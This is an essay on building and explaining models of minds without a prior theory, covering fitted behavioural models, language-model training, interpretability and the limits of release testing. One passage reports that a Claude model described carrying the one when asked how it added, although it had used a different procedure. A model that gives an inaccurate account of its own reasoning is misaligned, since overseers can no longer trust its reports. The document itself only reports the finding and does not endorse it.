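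The network's prediction suggests that the theory's real failure is on problem 1, where it seems to do quite well. The theory matches the actual choices less closely on problem 2, but that may be due to chance. If people choose A 60 percent of the time, three or fewer in a group of ten will choose it about 5 percent of the time. An experiment with thousands of problems will contain many such chance results, which a theory doesn't need to explain.

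Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to the Moral Machine, an online survey with about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save. They began with a simple model of moral choice and added principles where its predictions were worst compared with the network's. They found some unexpected patterns, for example that people seemed less inclined to put human life above animal life when the human was a criminal. Separate experiments with new participants confirmed three such patterns.

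This is the clearest case so far of researchers confirming a claim from a fitted model with a new experiment. But the claims describe how people's judgments vary, not the process that produces them.

Oh and Gobet review similar work on other behaviour. In 2021 Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 choices between gambles and found regularities that none of the 21 existing theories captured. The network also reproduced the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. But the value people gave to an outcome also depended on the other options, in a way no theory had formalised. Another network, trained on 82.8 million moves of four-in-a-row, exposed faults in a theory of how people plan moves in the game.

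The method depends on the network being right where it disagrees with the theory. If the network has learned a shortcut or a peculiarity of the data set, the researchers will add that to the theory. This is why the separate experiments on moral judgments were important.

### One black box for another

Serre and Pavlick argue that foundation models will help explain the brain only when researchers tie the models' computations to mechanisms. In their view, more data and larger networks will not necessarily reveal the brain's mechanisms, because brains developed under constraints of evolution and growth that the networks did not face. They therefore want researchers to study how the models work, connect the findings to existing theories, and design experiments to test the connection.

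Serre and Pavlick give an example of a hypothesis that such work could produce. In some language models, relations between words correspond to directions in the model's internal activity. Researchers can add one fixed pattern of activity to make the model turn "good" into "bad", and another to make it turn "good" into "bueno", and the same patterns work for other words. If human knowledge is organised similarly, neuroscientists should find comparable directions in brain activity. They think such a hypothesis would be useful even if the brain turned out to work differently.

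An obvious objection to using a fitted network to explain the brain is that nobody understands the network either. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that scientists now need models to explain their models, and describes researchers who fitted a second network to interpret one trained on brain recordings. It treats a theory as a short description of many observations that people can work through in their heads, and a network with millions of parameters doesn't fit that definition.

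A network is much easier to study than a brain, which weakens the objection. Tanaka and colleagues could calculate how much each of their network's 10,368 units contributed to any response, which nobody can do in a living retina. But a correct explanation of the network may be wrong about the retina. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify which features of a model they attribute to the brain. For example, a model can have the right sequence of processing stages even if it learned them in a way that no brain could.

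More fundamentally, a short explanation may not always exist. Colaço and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who wants to understand each stage of a network but thinks scientists should be prepared for "mechanisms that elude a concise mathematical description". Recognising acquaintances' faces is a plausible case, because any procedure must draw on stored information about each face, and no formula can shorten that information much. If Hasson and colleagues are right that brains fit enormous numbers of parameters to experience, much of perception could also lack a short explanation.

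The work on the retina gives some support to this view. The small circuits explain responses to flashes and moving bars, and Tanaka and colleagues could discard nearly all the detail because these stimuli are regular. They left less regular stimuli to later work. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that natural scenes activate many different combinations of units, so a short explanation of each laboratory effect may not add up to a short explanation of ordinary vision.

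Still, the learning rule behind an ability such as face recognition could have a short description even if the ability itself does not, as Poggio suggested when he added learning to Marr's levels. Colaço and colleagues also note that what scientists find intelligible changes as they get used to new ideas. Looking for short mechanisms is therefore reasonable, but failing to find one in a particular case would not prove that the fitted model is wrong.

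### What would validate an extracted theory

A theory taken from a fitted model needs the same kind of evidence as any other theory. Researchers have to state a mechanism, so that others can tell what would count against the theory, and derive a prediction that rival theories do not share. They also have to intervene in the system, because a model can predict an outcome accurately from something that does not cause it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

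Most of the work so far meets only part of this standard. Experiments with designed images test predictions, but they change what an animal sees rather than its circuit. The work on programs and tiny networks provides rules but no interventions to test them. The revised account of latency in the retina comes closest, because it includes a mechanism and explains the effect of blocking the ON pathway with a drug better than the old theory does. But that experiment was already in the literature, so the account has not yet passed a test designed to refute it.

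A fitted model can help researchers design such a test. Tanaka and colleagues suggest searching for stimuli to which a complex model and a simpler one respond differently, much as Golan and colleagues did with images of digits. For the missing flash, the most informative experiment would probably be to stop the inhibitory synapses from weakening while leaving the inhibition itself in place, if that can be done. The extracted circuits imply that the burst would still follow the rhythm of the flashes, while Ebert and colleagues' account implies that it would not.

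## AI systems built without a theory of intelligence

Engineers had no theory of the brain when they built machines that write, program and prove theorems. Nobody can yet explain in general how either the machines or people do these things. Some theorists had argued that such machines could not be built without a theory, so the record of AI engineering is evidence about whether theory has to come first.

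### Two arguments that theory must come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made the argument in a parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007). It describes a world in which people add by instinct, without knowing how. Their calculators look up answers in a table where experts have typed in the sums of numbers from zero to a hundred. The table has 101² = 10,201 entries, and the calculators return an error for 200 + 200. A table for all numbers of up to 20 digits would need 10⁴⁰ entries, but a child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length.

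The experts in the parable suggest ways around their ignorance. One wants a machine that learns sums by reading the Web. A second would scan every neuron in a brain, and a third would train a neural network to add without its makers learning how it does so. Yudkowsky thinks they are all avoiding the real task of finding the missing insight about what addition is. He compares them to people shooting blindfolded at a distant target, and argues that an idea won't work until you know it will.

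His real example is reasoning under uncertainty. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but news of a small earthquake makes a burglar less likely. This kind of reasoning is impossible in standard logic, where a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers devised dozens of patched versions of it before the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to treat such cases with networks of probabilities.

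The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion in *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. Deutsch was sure that artificial general intelligence, a program with all the mental abilities of a person, is possible, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he wrote that the field had made no progress in sixty years. In his view, the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and they do this as Popper described, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He argued that nobody could program this ability without first having a theory of it. He compared expecting a machine to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas with treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes another comparison he made, with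 people who expect skyscrapers to fly if they build them tall enough.

Deutsch also denied that anyone learns by extending past patterns. In a passage discussed in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he recalls seeing thousands of calendar dates in years that began with 19, without exception, and not being surprised when the years began with 20. One reader objected that people also learn from language, arithmetic and teachers, and that a learner with all of that would predict the change. Another replied that the size of a data set matters less than whether the process behind it stays the same, since noting the year every second instead of every day would not help. Both readers have a point, because a learner could predict the change from one page explaining how people number years, but not from more records of the same kind.

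### Fitting a model to human writing

Engineers who build language models use roughly the method mocked in the parable. They train a network to predict trillions of tokens of text, most of it written by people. Since writing is a human behaviour, the trained network is an input-output model of human behaviour. This is the largest trial so far of the data-first method, using records of behaviour instead of recordings of brains. The engineers build in very little about grammar, facts or reasoning, in line with Sutton's bitter lesson.

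The trial differs from Chomsky's computer that watches the view from a window because the model learns from human writing, which contains Newton's laws and instructions for long addition as well as descriptions of falling leaves. The model therefore learns partly from the results of centuries of theory-first work. But the text contains no validated theory of how people think, since nobody has written one.

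Engineers then train the model further by reward. In a typical version, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training changes the weights in proportion to

(R − R̄)·∇ ln p(answer),

where R is the reward for an answer, R̄ is the average reward for the group, and the last factor is the direction that makes the answer more probable. Suppose two of ten answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.2, so each right answer gets a push of 0.8 and each wrong one a push of −0.2. The theory of dopamine involves a similar comparison between the reward and an expected reward. At this stage the model is no longer only imitating a record, because it can be rewarded for an answer that no person has ever written.

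### How networks add

Researchers have looked inside networks that learned to add from examples. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock do after 12. The network saw about 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised them, but after much longer training it also got nearly all the other pairs right. The team found that it had converted the numbers into angles and combined them with formulas such as

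cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y.

On a clock with 113 positions, adding a number means turning the hand, and these formulas give the hand's final position. Nobody had programmed the method into the network, and it had no text to copy it from. The network had learned a rule that covers the whole test space, but that space was small, and the network could not even take 200 as an input.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned that explanation from text, but learned the procedure it used through training to predict sums.

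These networks do more than play back sums that people gave them, unlike the tape recorders in Yudkowsky's parable. However, the researchers had to discover the networks' methods afterwards, and they could check them easily because people already understand addition.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics offers a harder test, because a new proof cannot be in the training text. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians posed in 1991. Zhang (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, explains that waves can focus very sharply at particular moments. According to the conjecture, the most extreme focusing cannot last, so there is much less of it at a typical moment. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October,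 using a new auxiliary equation. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, followed the next day.

Another result in the same announcement is even stronger evidence that a model trained on human writing can do more than repeat it. The exponential time hypothesis holds that every method for solving a standard type of logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables takes time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Most computer scientists believed this, and according to Zhang hundreds of papers rely on it. OpenAI's model proved it false. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have given the opposite answer.

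*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also describes work that OpenAI had released earlier in October on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. The company counted 63 percent as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching, and most of the others were general proofs. An earlier result, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, came from a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*.

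### What the forecasts got right

Yudkowsky and Deutsch were wrong about what engineers could build without a theory. Deutsch was describing the programs of 2012, which could do nothing like what later systems can do, but he also gave reasons why he expected the approach to keep failing. Yudkowsky listed evolution among the misguided proposals, although evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of it. It was therefore always doubtful that a theory was necessary in principle, and the main question was how much computing and data building AI without one would take.

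Deutsch can still say these systems lack something. In a conversation in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be general intelligence, according to Windows Central. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says human thinking is mainly about choosing one's own motivations.

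The proofs of 2026 fall short of that standard because people chose the problems. In September, OpenAI's model solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had picked the problem after hearing rumours about rival work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also questioned whether they had taken their research direction from work he and a colleague were doing.

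In his 2012 essay, Deutsch put much less emphasis on choosing problems and mostly stressed the ability to create explanations. A model that proposes a new equation and builds a proof that survives checking seems to do part of this. Training by reward fits fairly well with Popper's phrase "trial and the elimination of error", which Deutsch quoted as an alternative to instruction from outside. Popper may therefore have been right about how new knowledge arises, even though Deutsch was wrong that engineers would have to study Popper first.

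Both writers correctly expected that people who skipped the theory would not understand what they built. A reader of *Artificial Addition* gave a better reason to worry about this than Yudkowsky's claim that the blindfolded shots would miss. The reader argued that a near miss could be worse than no shot at all, and called general AI "a William Tell target", after the archer who had to shoot an apple off his son's head.

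### Training AI on brain recordings

Text records only what people choose to write down, so some researchers have tried to give AI systems brain data as well. Branwen (2018), in *WBE and DRL*, collected early examples of an idea he credits to an online commentator called starspawn0. Engineers would record many people's brain activity or eye movements while they look at pictures, for example, and train a network both to do its task and to match these records. This approach falls between scanning and copying a whole brain and training a network from nothing. It aims to capture what human brains have in common rather than reproduce any particular person's brain.

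A rough calculation shows the attraction. When a person sorts an image into one of 1,000 categories, the label carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information. A noisy measurement carries at most

½·log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance)

bits. If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, this is about 0.16 bits, so 1,000 independent measurements from a brain scan could carry about 160. Real scans carry less than this suggests, because neighbouring patches of brain respond alike, and much of what they do carry may be useless for the task.

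Researchers have since measured some benefits of training on brain data. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained image networks to treat two pictures as similar when they produced similar responses in the visual cortex of mice. The recorded responses were so noisy that the team used a fitted model's predictions of them instead. The networks did about as well as ordinary ones on clean images and substantially better on noisy ones. In 2025 Omer Moussa and Mariya Toneva tuned speech models on brain scans from several people at once. The tuned models predicted brain activity up to 50 percent better and needed about a fifth as much data from a new person.

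The second result is mostly about predicting brain activity, which the models were tuned to do. It is useful for neuroscience but is weaker evidence about whether brain data makes AI more capable. Toneva points out that tuning a large model takes more brain data than a single study usually provides. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists the method among ways that neuroscience might make AI safer, and describes many of these proposals as embryonic. Branwen suspected from the start that more ordinary data would usually work better, and so far that has been the main route to progress. When Donoso proposed brain recordings for foundation models in 2026, the approach was still untried at that scale.

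Neuroscience has probably contributed more to AI through ideas than through recordings. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) go further in *NeuroAI and Beyond* and say that the major leaps in AI all came from neuroscience. Their best example is the convolutional network, which Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun based on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex. Their claim about attention, the mechanism at the centre of language models, is weaker, because engineers developed it to help translation programs pick out the relevant words in a sentence, and it only loosely resembles attention in the brain. Still, engineers without a theory of intelligence had partial theories of learning and perception to draw on.

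### Byrnes's case for learning principles

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks that people who want to build something like a brain should work out how it learns and ignore most of its biological detail. He argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can understand what it does and write a program that does the same. The cells may do the job in an extremely complicated way, but the useful relation between their inputs and outputs has to be much simpler. People who try to copy the circuit without knowing its purpose cannot tell which details they can leave out.

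The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument from cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear by passing signals to the auditory nerve. Engineers had to find out which features of sound the nerve must receive and reproduce those well enough, but they did not have to simulate the fluids and membranes of the inner ear. The work on stiff and sloppy combinations of parameters also supports this argument, since it shows how a system's behaviour can be insensitive to most of its details.

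Byrnes distinguishes the brain's learning methods from what a person has learned. He estimates that about 96 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns its contents from scratch during life. If so, a short description of the learning methods might be enough to build a similar machine, even if no one could ever summarise what an adult knows. Deutsch had also expected a short explanation of intelligence, because people have an ability that apes lack but differ little from them genetically. A reader of his essay pointed out that if intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three of them, the fourth may be small, but someone who builds a mind still has to supply all four.

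Other researchers think that understanding is unnecessary here too. They would record everything a mouse senses and does in a closely monitored enclosure, then train a network to control a simulated mouse in the same way. The recordings would show how the mouse's actions and sensations affect each other, which recordings from a head-fixed mouse leave out. But the network would reliably copy the mouse only in situations that had arisen in the enclosure or that the network's inductive bias happened to suit.

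Language models support Byrnes's view only in part. Their learning rule is short, as he expects the brain's to be, and engineers know it exactly. Knowing it was enough to build the models, which supports his advice to look for the learning rule. But no one has been able to predict from the rule how a particular trained model will respond to an unfamiliar request. A theory of how the brain learns might likewise not predict what a particular brain will do.

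### Release tests as samples

Without a theory of intelligence, companies rely on testing a model before they release it, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible requests of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

Testers can estimate an upper limit on a model's failure rate if the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. If the model fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N, so testers who see no failures can be fairly confident that the true share is no higher than that. After 30,000 trials without a failure, p could still be 1 in 10,000, and a service that answered a billion requests a day could fail 100,000 times a day.

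The limit no longer applies when the requests change. Zador and colleagues mention medical imaging programs that perform worse at a different hospital, with other scanners and patients. Some users of a language model also search for requests that make it fail, so even a very rare failure may turn up often.

A model with a high score can also be unreliable, and testers who ask each question only once cannot detect this. Suppose a model gets 97 percent of a set of easy questions right when it tries each one once. If it always missed the same 3 percent and always got the rest right, it would still score 97 percent when it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row. But if it had a 97 percent chance on every question and each try were independent, it would get all five tries right only 86 percent of the time.

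Nobody has a theory that predicts where such errors will occur or which problems a model will solve. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI got its 372 results by giving its model about 4,000 open problems, and trying them was the way to find out which ones the model could solve.

The lack of a theory matters more when a failure could be catastrophic. A model may pass a safety test because its training made it safe, or only because it is not yet capable enough to do serious harm. Limited ability will offer less reassurance as models improve, so passing the same tests would have to be evidence that a later model is safe even though it could do serious harm.

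### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Engineers have often built machines that nobody could fully explain. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before there was a science of heat and work. James Watt greatly improved the engine in the 1760s after measuring how much steam a model wasted. From 1811 mine managers in Cornwall published monthly figures for how much water each pumping engine raised per bushel of coal, and engineers copied the best designs, much as AI companies now compete on benchmarks.

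In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how efficient a heat engine could be. An ideal engine might take 100 units of heat from a boiler, turn 25 into work and release 75 into cold water. It wastes nothing, so it can run in reverse, using 25 units of work to move 75 units of heat from the water and return 100 to the boiler. If another engine working between the same temperatures could get 30 units of work from 100 of heat, it could drive the first engine in reverse and have 5 units of work left over. The boiler would have lost no heat overall, and the extra work would have come from cooling the water. A ship with this pair of engines could cross the ocean without fuel. That is impossible, so no engine working between the same temperatures can be more efficient than the ideal one.

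Carnot believed, wrongly, that heat was an indestructible fluid, and the argument above is a later version of his. In the 1850s Lord Kelvin and Rudolf Clausius put it on a sound basis, which led to the formula

greatest possible efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26 percent. For steam at 600 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, it is 65 percent.

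Engineers learned from Carnot's theory that better pistons and valves could improve an engine's efficiency only up to a limit, and that hotter steam would raise that limit. Rudolf Diesel started from the theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s, and Kelvin realised that an engine run backwards could heat a building. Carnot's formula applies to every heat engine, including those nobody has built. Scaling laws are closer to the Cornish coal figures, because they summarise models that engineers have already trained.

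The history therefore supports the engineers' reply that a machine can come first. It also suggests what they are missing, although thermodynamics did not make steam engines safe. Boilers went on exploding long after Carnot, and better steel, regular inspection and legal standards did more to stop it. Those standards relied on humbler theories. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is approximately

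pressure × radius/thickness.

Engineers can calculate a boiler's safety margin before it is used, but nobody can yet do this for a language model. At a pressure of 1 megapascal, about ten times that of the atmosphere, the stress in the wall of a boiler with a radius of 0.75 metres and a wall 12 millimetres thick is 62.5 megapascals. Ordinary steel breaks at around 400 megapascals, so the boiler has a wide margin if it is sound.
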